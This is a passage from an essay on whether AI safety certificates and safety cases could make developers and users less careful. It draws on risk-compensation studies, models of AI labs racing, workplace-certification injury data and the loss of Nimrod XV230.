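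Experiments on individual drivers find some compensation. Streff and Geller (1988) had people drive a go-kart with or without a belt. Belted and unbelted groups drove at similar speeds, but people who switched from no belt to a belt sped up more than people who wore one throughout. In a Dutch study with an instrumented car, Janssen (1994) found that habitual non-wearers drove somewhat faster once they wore a belt. Perhaps people take more risk mainly when they can compare having the protection with not having it. If so, people who used an AI system before it was certified would be more likely to become less careful than people who started using it afterwards.

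The bicycle-helmet experiments had conflicting results. Gamble and Walker (2016) gave 80 adults an eye-tracking device mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap, then had them inflate a balloon on a computer screen, where each pump earned more but could burst it. Helmet wearers took more risk, even though the helmet offered no protection in this task. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) tested 35 cyclists on a real downhill road, with and without a helmet. Regular helmet users rode more slowly without one. People unused to helmets rode at the same speed either way, so wearing one did not make them reckless.

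*Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmet use is associated with riskier behaviour, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from one laboratory. Many of the studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who did not. Cautious people may be more likely to wear them, which would hide some of any extra risk-taking that helmets cause.

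During the COVID-19 pandemic, some officials worried that people who wore masks would stop washing their hands. In *Is Risk Compensation Threatening Public health in the Covid-19 Pandemic?* (BMJ, 2020), Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau cited six experiments on masks, covering more than 2,000 households, that had also recorded hand hygiene. None showed that masks reduced handwashing, and in two the mask groups reported washing their hands more. They argued that the idea of risk compensation did more harm than the behaviour itself, because the idea delayed useful measures. The experiments do not fully support that conclusion, since none set out to test risk compensation.

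Their argument applies only partly to AI. A mask filters air whatever its wearer believes, so the wearer has to become much more careless to end up worse off. A safety certificate protects people only through the work done to earn it. If a developer changed nothing to pass, the certificate adds no protection, and any drop in care leaves people less safe than before.

Studies that find no compensation may also have measured behavior too soon. Drivers need time to learn that their cars have become safer, according to *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay about safety work on AI. The essay also repeats an old thought experiment in which everyone drives more carefully because a metal spike on the steering wheel points at the driver's chest. So the dispute is over how large the response is and where it occurs. The evidence for a large response is especially strong, according to the essay, in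 NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where driving slightly faster often decides who wins.

### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund, a traffic-safety researcher, proposed four conditions for risk compensation in *Risky Business* (2000). People have to notice a safety measure, feel that it affects them, have a reason to behave differently, and be free to do so. For example, a driver who doesn't know the car has a stronger frame won't drive faster because of it, and neither will a driver stuck in heavy traffic.

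An AI developer will almost certainly know that its model passed a safety test. It also has a motive to take more risk, since releasing earlier brings in customers and testing less saves money, and it usually decides how much more to test and when to release. The developer may not feel better protected, though. Its engineers know what the test left out, and testing alone doesn't make the model safer. Passing gives them good reason to feel safer only if they were unsure about the hazard and the test was hard enough to reduce that uncertainty. Executives who see only that the model passed may take the result as stronger evidence of safety than the engineers do.

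Users vary more in how they respond. Many never see the certificate, because it is in a contract that someone else negotiated. Those who do see it may overestimate its effect, for instance by assuming that a security report covers medical accuracy. Checking the AI's output is tedious, so most users have a motive to do less of it, though a nurse who would be held responsible for a wrong dose has a strong motive to continue. The nurse may also have to keep checking if the hospital requires a second signature, whereas a person using a chatbot at home can stop.

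By these conditions, a developer in close competition is more like a NASCAR driver than a cyclist riding downhill. Helmet studies may be a fair guide to how some users respond to added protection, but they could badly understate developers' response.

### When safer technology raises total risk

*Notes on risk compensation* describes a single AI lab with no rivals. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, S, and the lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the lab. Otherwise the lab gets C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the AI system. It chooses C to maximise:

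e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

As C increases, the payoff rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab increases C until the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, or deploys nothing if S is below k. If it deploys, its chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)). The table shows what happens when outsiders double their safety work from S = 2 to S = 4.

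| Value of life without the system (k) | Survival before | Survival after, if the lab does not respond | Survival after the lab responds | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (worse than the catastrophe) | 22% | 47% | 29% | 75% |
| 0 (as bad as the catastrophe) | 37% | 61% | 37% | 100% |
| 1 (better than the catastrophe) | 61% | 78% | 47% | 178% |

The last row describes the most ordinary attitude and has the worst result. A lab that values life without the system has something to lose, so it starts out cautious, but safety work leads it to give up much of that caution. The lab accepts a lower chance of survival in return for a much more capable system, which is the right choice by its own standards.

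This assumes that more capability is always worth having. Suppose instead that the lab gains nothing from going beyond C = 3. With k = 1, it reaches that limit at S = 4. If outsiders double their safety work again, to S = 8, the lab stays at C = 3 and survival rises from 47% to 69%. Aviation followed a similar course. Early improvements made people willing to fly, which led to more crashes than if no one had flown, and later ones made each flight much safer.

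A reader of the essay objected that AI labs have little restraint to give up. Its author mostly agreed about the present but thought this could change. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies were publicly supporting a slower pace. If companies do slow down, safety credentials become riskier in one respect, because a company that is holding back can use a good test result as a reason to speed up.

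#### Adding rivals

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models competing companies that can each build a safer system or a more capable one. The more capable system earns more if it causes no disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) measures the trade-off as the percentage of safety a company loses for each 1% gain in performance if its safety spending stays the same. If that figure is 0.5%, a 10% gain in performance reduces safety by about 5%.

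A safety breakthrough makes every existing system safer, but it also makes it feasible to build more capable systems that had been too dangerous. A company that declines to build one may lose to a rival that builds one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that this kind of pressure affected human players too. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can erase the entire benefit of a breakthrough when companies are operating well below the highest performance they could practically reach. Companies already at that limit cannot easily increase performance, so safety improvements reduce risk. Large improvements help more reliably than small ones because they bring companies to that limit.

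Total risk rises only if two further conditions hold: the breakthrough makes systems safer at every level of performance, including the most dangerous, and the model uses a particular formula for how performance determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation, which built the web app with Trager, considers both conditions restrictive and a net increase highly unlikely in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, is less reassuring about rival states. In its model, if states are not yet deploying their riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer.

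*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how labs offset part of the benefit of better safety research by developing AI faster. Three labs race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. Each puts 50% of its computing power into making its AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But waiting for more safety research now removes less danger, so the labs raise the share to 61% and the risk falls only to 66%. When the productivity of safety research improves by 25% to 100%, the labs' faster pace cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

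Gan applies this range to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit how fast they develop. If the audits made safety research more productive, the labs in the model would speed up and lose about the same share of the safety gain, but risk would still fall. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the range shows that a partial offset is plausible but is not a measurement of its size. The direction of the effect also depends on how productive safety research is to begin with. When it is 25% less productive than in the main case, waiting achieves so little that the labs race at 95%. Raising productivity to the main-case level slows them to 50%, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

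Fudenberg and Koh find a similar split with two companies. In their model, disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. If being ahead of the threshold is very dangerous, the companies pace themselves. If it is only slightly dangerous, they race. Between these extremes, either outcome can sustain itself. A measure that makes being ahead of the threshold less dangerous can therefore set off a race, while one that makes the threshold rise faster favours restraint. A credential that mainly reassures developers is closer to the first kind of measure.

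### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can do harm even if nobody becomes less careful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Without it she will fall soon and break a few bones, and with it she will fall from higher up and may die. It would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

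1. A safety failure will certainly occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

If AI has a 10% chance of such a failure each year, the first failure comes after ten years on average. A safety measure that halves the chance delays it to twenty years on average, and by then the systems are far more powerful. The philosophers do not apply this argument to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not lead to more dangerous instruments.

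The premise that failure is certain is the easiest to doubt. If the yearly chance of failure starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to achieve while destruction takes no precision, and that even a brief lapse would be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. These are reasons to think failure is likely, but the premise requires it to be certain. If a measure halves the chance of ever failing and doubles the damage from a failure, the expected damage stays the same. The argument then depends on whether damage grows faster than the chance of failure shrinks, and nobody has measured either.

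Developers can also stop before a disaster happens. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies develop a technology until the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit. If each sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. When the danger is lower, that point is further out, but the companies may still reach it without a disaster. If they find out too slowly that a rival has stopped, however, there are outcomes in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain.

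Another objection is that later failures matter too. The philosophers describe a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first successful attack will be the much larger one on the town, but we should obviously still save the village. They grant that such cases are complicated, but reply that AI disasters are less predictable and that a good safety record could attract funding and bring the worst disaster sooner. They also consider whether a serious early failure might teach developers enough to prevent later ones. Their main answer is that the reasoning about one climb applies equally to the next, but this assumes that the climber learns nothing from falling, which is the point in dispute.

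Safety nets would seem to help a climber more than chalk does, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that damage is harder to repair than to cause, and that measures to limit damage may also postpone failure. They concede that handles fixed to the rock could be worthwhile because a falling climber can grab one, even though handles also help her climb higher.

The premise about rising power fits some safety measures much better than others. A test that blocks the release of a dangerous model keeps the most powerful systems out of use, so it need not make the first failure worse. A certificate that attracts customers and investment, and leaves the developer free to build a larger system, is more likely to make that failure worse.

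## Do certified companies become safer or more careless?

Workplace safety certification is the best-measured comparison for AI credentials, because many thousands of companies hold the same certificate and governments count their injuries. An American study found that injuries fell by about a fifth after certification, while a larger Danish study found almost no change. Neither found that certified workplaces became more dangerous, although companies in both could have become somewhat less careful without the results showing it. The evidence on rare disasters is much weaker.

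### What the certificates require

OHSAS 18001 was the leading international standard for managing health and safety at work. The British Standards Institution published it in 1999. *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) explains that a company has to identify hazards, assess their risks, introduce controls, and measure those controls to keep improving them. An independent auditor then checks the system. For example, a furniture factory might list its saws as a hazard, fit guards, train the operators and review every injury.

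The standard sets no limit on injuries, as Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on occupational safety, acknowledges in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast from the certification company LRQA. The furniture factory could have more injuries than its competitors and still pass, as long as it followed the required procedures.

ISO published ISO 45001, the successor to OHSAS 18001, in 2018. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), the new standard is more detailed, gives workers a larger role in spotting hazards, and covers harms such as burnout and repetitive strain. It shares its overall structure with ISO's other management-system standards, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Researchers have mostly studied the older standard because they need several years of injury records from before and after certification.

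### Separating safer companies from companies made safer

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, matched certification records to American injury data from 1995 to 2016. Ten certification bodies supplied the name, address and certification date of every American site they had certified, just over 1,300 certifications in all. The injury data came from a government survey, mandatory for private employers, that goes to nearly 230,000 randomly chosen workplaces a year. The study included about 300 certified sites, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*.

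Safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate. The odds that a site would adopt the standard within two years fell by 21% with each additional injury or illness there, and by 36% with each additional case serious enough to keep someone off work.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified sites would therefore flatter the certificate. Suppose that certified sites go from 4 injuries per 100 workers to 2.88 after certification, while other sites go from 5 to 4.5 over the same years. The certified sites end up with 36% fewer injuries than the others, but they had 20% fewer to begin with. A difference-in-differences comparison looks at the changes instead. Injuries at certified sites fell to 72% of their earlier level and injuries elsewhere fell to 90%, so the change linked to certification is:

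0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, or 20% fewer injuries.

Viswanathan and colleagues combined this method with propensity-score matching, which pairs each certified site with an uncertified one that had seemed about as likely to seek certification. They estimated that certification reduced total injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those leading to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. Cottam reports that, in an earlier version of the study, their estimate for the most severe cases was imprecise.

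The method controls for constant differences between sites, but not for changes that coincide with certification. If a new director buys safer machines and applies for the certificate in the same year, the estimated effect of certification will include the effect of the machines.

The 20% reduction in injuries is also a net figure. The new procedures might have cut injuries by 30% if everyone had stayed as careful as before, but workers relaxed and lost a third of that gain. So if the estimate is right, reduced care offset less than all of the gain on average, but it could still have offset a substantial part.

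#### The Danish and Canadian results

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 similar uncertified ones. The certified workplaces already had 14% fewer severe accidents two years before certification, and had 15% fewer three years after it. Dyreborg and colleagues suggest that either safer workplaces chose certification or companies made their improvements while preparing for the audit. Lo and colleagues estimate that preparation usually takes 6 to 18 months, so a difference two years before certification favours the first explanation.

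The Danish workplaces seem to have gained little from certification, but they didn't become noticeably more dangerous afterward. The margins of error are wide enough that a 10% rise or fall could have gone undetected. European law already requires employers to assess workplace risks, which may be one reason certification helped less in Denmark than in the United States.

Canadian provinces run a similar scheme called the Certificate of Recognition. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones and found that injuries causing lost working time fell by 28% relative to the uncertified firms. The benefit was confined to construction and to larger firms. It was greatest among recently certified firms, which could mean that care fades or that the scheme has improved. ConstructConnect reports smaller reductions of 19% in Saskatchewan and 9% in British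 Columbia and Alberta.

### Fewer injuries or fewer reports?

A certified company has a reason to record fewer injuries. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* explains that certified firms in Alberta can cut their insurance premiums by up to 20% if they bring the cost of claims below a target. A firm could do this by preventing accidents or by giving a roofer with a broken wrist desk work so that he loses no working time. In Ontario, injuries that caused no lost time did not fall, which is consistent with some relabelling of this kind. The American results are evidence against relabelling, because it should have increased the number of workers on restricted duties, and that number fell.

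Leaving injuries out of the records is harder to rule out. If a site recorded every injury before certification and only four in five afterwards, its injuries would also appear to fall by 20%. Severe accidents are harder to hide, so the Danish figures are probably more trustworthy on this point.

*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017) covers six Iranian manufacturers from 1999 to 2009, three of which earned the certificate. At one certified company, yearly injuries fell from an average of 15.9 per 100 employees before certification to 4.9 afterwards, though they had already been falling for several years. Injury rates at the other two barely changed. Ghahramani and Summala found no reliable reduction across all six companies, but a study with only three certified companies could easily miss an effect of 20%.

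They suspected that departments had not reported some injuries to the safety office, perhaps deliberately, and especially after certification. The companies' own files showed 5.8 injuries a year per 100 employees, while the national insurance figure for all industries was 0.25. Factory work is more dangerous than average, but hardly 23 times as dangerous, so many injuries probably never reached the insurer.

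A Spanish study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019), seems to show more deaths at certified firms than at others. Managers at 5,147 firms reported their accidents from the previous two years in a survey. Certified firms averaged fewer minor accidents per 1,000 employees (54 against 62) and fewer serious ones (0.80 against 1.27), but more deaths (0.59 against 0.05). Only the difference in deaths was statistically significant.

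That difference could come from very few accidents, because the averages weight every firm equally regardless of size. One death at a firm with ten employees counts as 100 deaths per 1,000 employees, which raises the average for the 1,898 certified firms by 0.05. About ten such deaths would account for the whole difference. Certification was also more common in dangerous industries such as construction and metalworking. The survey covers a single period, so it cannot show whether firms became more dangerous after certification or sought the certificate because their work was already dangerous.

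Some of the firms counted as certified may not have held the certificate. The survey classed 37% of its firms as certified, including a third of those in agriculture, yet Lo and colleagues report only 56,251 certificates worldwide in 2009. The 37% looks too high, even for a survey that over-represented large firms. Such errors would make any real difference between the groups harder to detect.

| Study | Certified group | Source of accident data | Result | Risk of under-reporting |
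|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues, US | About 300 sites | Employers' answers to a compulsory survey | 20% fewer injuries after certification | Moderate |
| Dyreborg and colleagues, Denmark | 805 workplaces | National insurance register | Severe accidents 14% lower before, 15% lower after | Lower for severe accidents |
| Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues, Spain | 1,898 firms | Interviews with managers | Deaths higher, other differences not significant | High for minor accidents |
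| Ghahramani and Summala, Iran | 3 companies | Company files | Injuries fell at one of the three | High |

The American and Danish studies deserve the most weight, because they followed many workplaces over time and compared them with similar ones.

### Do companies show moral licensing?

Injury counts cannot show why a company became more or less careful. Researchers looking for moral licensing in companies have mostly studied corporate social responsibility (voluntary good works such as charitable giving) rather than safety certificates.

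In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) examined 49 Fortune 500 companies. Those that had done more good were more likely to treat employees, customers or others badly later. The link was stronger when the chief executive cultivated a moral image, which resembles the finding that individuals behave worse after doing good mainly when others are watching. In a University of California press release about the study, Nealon puts the rate at roughly one bad act for every five good ones.

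That ratio describes a correlation, and a company that cancelled five charity programmes would not necessarily commit one fewer offence. Ormiston and Wong chose firms whose chief executives received substantial press coverage. Journalists and ratings agencies watch such firms closely and may record more of both their good and bad acts. A company that expects trouble may also invest in good works beforehand, as people sometimes do when they fear looking prejudiced.

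List and Momeni (2021) avoided these problems by running an experiment. They set up a firm and hired more than 1,500 people online to transcribe images, paying part of the wage in advance. Workers could cheat by keeping the advance and doing nothing, or by claiming that readable images were unreadable. Some workers were told that the firm would donate to UNICEF. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni report that 24% more workers cheated when the firm donated.

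Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* reports that cheating was most common when the firm said it donated "on behalf of" the workers. It also describes a second experiment in which the firm moved part of the wage to charity. Moving 5% of the wage increased cheating by 25%, and moving 29% increased it by 53%. Those workers also earned less, so lower pay, rather than a feeling of virtue, may explain the increase.

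By contrast, Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found that workers lied less about the calls they had made when their employer gave to charity. The researchers hired 697 online workers to make five market-research calls each to numbers that the researchers secretly owned. Every call went to voicemail, so the researchers could compare the messages left with the calls each worker claimed to have made. Workers falsely claimed 0.65 fewer calls on average when the employer gave away a pair of glasses for each pair it sold, and 0.54 fewer when they signed a pledge of honesty. Neither measure reduced false claims for bonuses.

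Burbano and Chiles also note that, in an early version of List and Momeni's study, the effect was statistically significant only with the "on behalf of" wording. Perhaps workers feel licensed to misbehave when they share the credit for a good deed, but feel obliged to behave well when the credit belongs to their employer. If so, a safety certificate is more likely to make engineers feel free to take risks when managers present it as the engineers' own achievement than when a compliance department earns it without involving them.

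Neither experiment closely resembles work at an AI company. The workers had known their employer for minutes, and they cheated the employer rather than neglecting a precaution that protected someone else. Engineers who skip a safety test may believe they are helping their employer by releasing the product sooner.

### Certificates that change nothing

A certified company can be careless even if certification didn't make it so. This can happen through decoupling, in which a company's formal procedures have little effect on its daily work. For example, an AI company might write a register of its models' risks for the auditor and not open it again until the next audit, while its engineers keep working as they always had.

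Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues think decoupling helps to explain the weak link between certification and accidents in Spain. In their view, firms in dangerous industries face pressure to look responsible, and a certificate relieves that pressure whether or not working practices change.

If a company's procedures are decoupled from its daily work, it should have about as many accidents after certification as before. Moral licensing should increase accidents or cancel part of an improvement. The flat Danish accident record looks more like decoupling, but it could also mean that the companies already did most of what the standard requires before they were certified.

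Lo and colleagues tested whether certification was only for show, in which case they expected certified firms to win more sales but otherwise stay the same. Among 211 American manufacturers, sales did grow faster than at similar firms, but productivity and profits also improved. From two years before certification to the year of certification, violations of safety rules fell relative to those at similar firms. This suggests that preparing for the audit led to real changes. However, violations include only the breaches that inspectors found, and fewer violations need not mean fewer injuries.

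In a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, Uhrenholdt Madsen, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2022) found that certified workplaces reported more effort on both procedures and practical safety measures. Companies that had adopted the standard only for appearances might have given the same answers. Audit scores from Canada are more informative. Link2Build's *Measuring the ‘COR effect’* reports a clear difference in injury rates between firms that passed with the minimum score of 80% and firms that scored at least 96%. A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell these firms apart. Most of the difference in injury rates came from six of the audit's 14 parts, including hazard control, training and inspections.

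### From common injuries to rare AI failures

Researchers can detect certification's effect on common injuries more easily than its effect on rare disasters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in accidents, they need about 350 accidents at uncertified sites and 280 at the same number of certified sites, even if the sites are otherwise alike. If an uncertified site has five injuries a year, 70 sites in each group would be enough for a one-year study. If a disaster strikes one uncertified site in 1,000 each year, a one-year study would need about 350,000 sites in each group.

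Only a handful of companies develop the most powerful AI models, so this kind of comparison will never be possible for catastrophes. A clean record would also prove little. If 20 certified developers went five years without a catastrophe, the yearly risk at each could still be 3%, because even at that risk there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of no catastrophes.

Researchers also cannot safely infer the risk of disasters from the number of ordinary injuries. In 2008 BP's chief executive said the company's safety record was among the best in its industry. Two years later an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 people after managers had missed warning signs. An oil company can have few falls and cuts and still run a high risk of an explosion, because measures that prevent falls, such as handrails, don't control the pressure in a well. Ghahramani and Summala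 cite a 1988 study of South African mines in which a safety rating system did not reduce deaths.

The injury studies therefore give some reason to hope that a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 will reduce frequent errors, such as wrong answers from a customer-service chatbot, if it logs and investigates them. They offer almost no guidance on whether the same company will prevent its model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

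Carelessness can also last longer when failures are rare. A factory that relaxes its precautions will soon see more injuries and can correct itself. An AI developer that relaxes its safeguards against a catastrophe may see no difference for years, and each quiet year may make the safeguards seem less necessary. Investigators may discover the lapse only after an accident, as they did after a British Nimrod aircraft with a completed safety case caught fire and crashed in 2006.

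## Can safety cases and checklists create false confidence?

A safety case can leave people more confident than its evidence justifies. The best-known example is the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006, eighteen months after officials finished its safety case. However, many of those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe before anyone wrote the safety case, so it probably confirmed their complacency more than it caused it. Surgical checklists can also mislead managers, because hospitals sometimes record a checklist as complete when staff skipped much of it, but there is little sign that checklists have made operations more dangerous.

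### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft based on the Comet airliner. The first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) was XV230, in 1969. The Nimrod's makers ran a hot-air duct through the lower fuselage, extended it in about 1979, and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Leaking fuel could then reach pipes at about 400°C, in a compartment that had no fire suppression and that the crew could not access.

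Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, listed many earlier warnings in two speeches. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s didn't cause a disaster, and people came to regard them as normal (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). In 1998 a report on the Nimrod fleet warned that resources were shrinking while demands grew. In November 2004 the hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227.

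By then the Ministry of Defence was having a safety case written. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

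Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) blames BAE, the project team and QinetiQ. Its summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, states that BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team failed to read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then graded H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's former leader told the inquest they had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable".

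On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received fire and smoke warnings. According to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), the aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute, and within two minutes the camera operator reported flames behind the engines. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but six minutes after the first warning another pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that had overflowed during refuelling and touched the hot duct.

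*The Nimrod Review* concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. It attributed the safety case's failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise.

### Did the safety case make anyone less careful?

The Nimrod safety case was bad, but it made the aircraft more dangerous only if it led someone to drop a precaution they would otherwise have taken.

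The Nimrod safety case probably did not give false confidence to the crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, because very few of them knew it existed, according to Haddon-Cave. It is also unlikely to have made BAE's staff overconfident. They already believed the aircraft was safe, which helps to explain why they prepared the safety case badly.

Some of the neglect also began too early for the safety case to have caused it. UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, which reproduces part of the Review, criticises managers for failing to monitor trends in fuel leaks or to analyse past duct failures between 1998 and 2006. Work on the safety case did not start until three years into that period. The ministry was reorganising and cutting costs throughout, and the organisation that supported the aircraft had a target of saving 20% in five years.

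The project team and QinetiQ are the most likely to have become less careful. The Review found that BAE's presentation had lulled their representatives into a false sense of security. Haddon-Cave also describes a mistaken assumption that people could relax once they had outsourced the safety case to the original manufacturer. On his account, people began to relax when they commissioned the safety case, before it was complete.

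The safety case may also have done harm by making the hazard seem settled. For three decades nobody had properly assessed the risk of a duct fire. BAE at least gave the hazard a number and left it open in its analysis, which brought the organisation closer to recognising the danger. The project team then called the hazard tolerable, so anyone who later consulted the file would have found an official reason not to worry. When the duct burst on XV227, a team that had been told its hazard analysis was finished had less reason to treat the burst as a warning. This is plausible, but the team might have dismissed the burst anyway, as others had dismissed decades of leaks.

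The case therefore fits false assurance in a small group within an organisation that was already complacent. Moral licensing adds little to the explanation, because people who think an aircraft is safe may neglect it whether or not they feel virtuous. The credential was also never sound, so the case provides little evidence about how people behave after a competent safety review.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the best-known critic of safety cases, draws a harsher lesson from the accident. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, she uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it so. She adds that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases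 had become "positively dangerous", but in the same speech he called the method invaluable when used properly, and his report recommended keeping a reformed version.

### Safety work that could not have found the danger

Some safety work raises confidence even though it had little chance of revealing a problem. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call this "probative blindness". They see it in everyday safety work as well as in past accidents, and they want investigators to be able to look for it in work that is still under way.

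One way to test for it is to ask how likely the same result would have been if the system were dangerous. Suppose that managers are 90% sure an aircraft is safe, and that a review approves 95% of safe aircraft. If the review also approves 90% of dangerous ones, its approval should make the managers only 90.5% sure:

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.905

If they wrongly believe that the review approves only 10% of dangerous aircraft, they will put the chance of danger at 1.2% when it is really 9.5%, about eight times as high. They will make this error even though nobody lied to them and the review did what it was designed to do.

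Part of the Nimrod safety case was blind in this sense. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the task was to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, rather than to look for gaps. Design documents describe an aircraft as its makers intended it, so they would look much the same whether or not the fuel couplings had started to leak 30 years later.

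The handover failed in another way. BAE's reports listed the open hazards, which showed that the work was unfinished, but the people who relied on the reports didn't read them. A better method of analysis would not have helped these people, though it might have helped the engineers working from old documents.

Railway audits before the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London provide a second example. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen's public inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. Many checked whether a company complied with its accepted safety case but seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave quotes this evidence to show that the Nimrod's problems were not new. A company can pass every such audit even if its safety case overlooks a hazard such as a badly placed signal.

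A blind activity doesn't necessarily make anyone less careful. If the managers in the example would have run the same inspections at 90% confidence as at 98.8%, their error wastes only the money spent on the review. The error becomes dangerous when they use the extra confidence to justify cancelling an inspection or extending an aircraft's working life.

### The dispute over safety cases

Leveson's main objection is that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons why it is safe. A regulator who reads the argument may then adopt the same frame of mind instead of challenging it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting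 that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

The form of the document can make the problem worse. Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top and the supporting arguments and evidence below. Haddon-Cave had seen diagrams that were yards long, and warned that engineers can build the argument to fit the top claim, when the claim should follow from the argument. He also cites Tim Kelly, a leading developer of the method, who warned that elaborate coloured diagrams give both their makers and their readers a warm sense of overconfidence. Calculating confidence numerically may not help. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed technique gives trustworthy results. Researchers who propose a technique usually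 show one example with a plausible answer instead of testing the technique.

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, doubted the concern about confirmation bias in *NYTimes*, a 2014 thread on the System Safety Mailing List. He asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf don't suffer badly from it. They often work for the manufacturers, which gives them a motive to find the designs safe, yet airliners rarely crash. The example suggests that reviewers can overcome the bias, but it is a weak defence of safety cases because regulators do not require them to certify airliners, as Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) point out in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*

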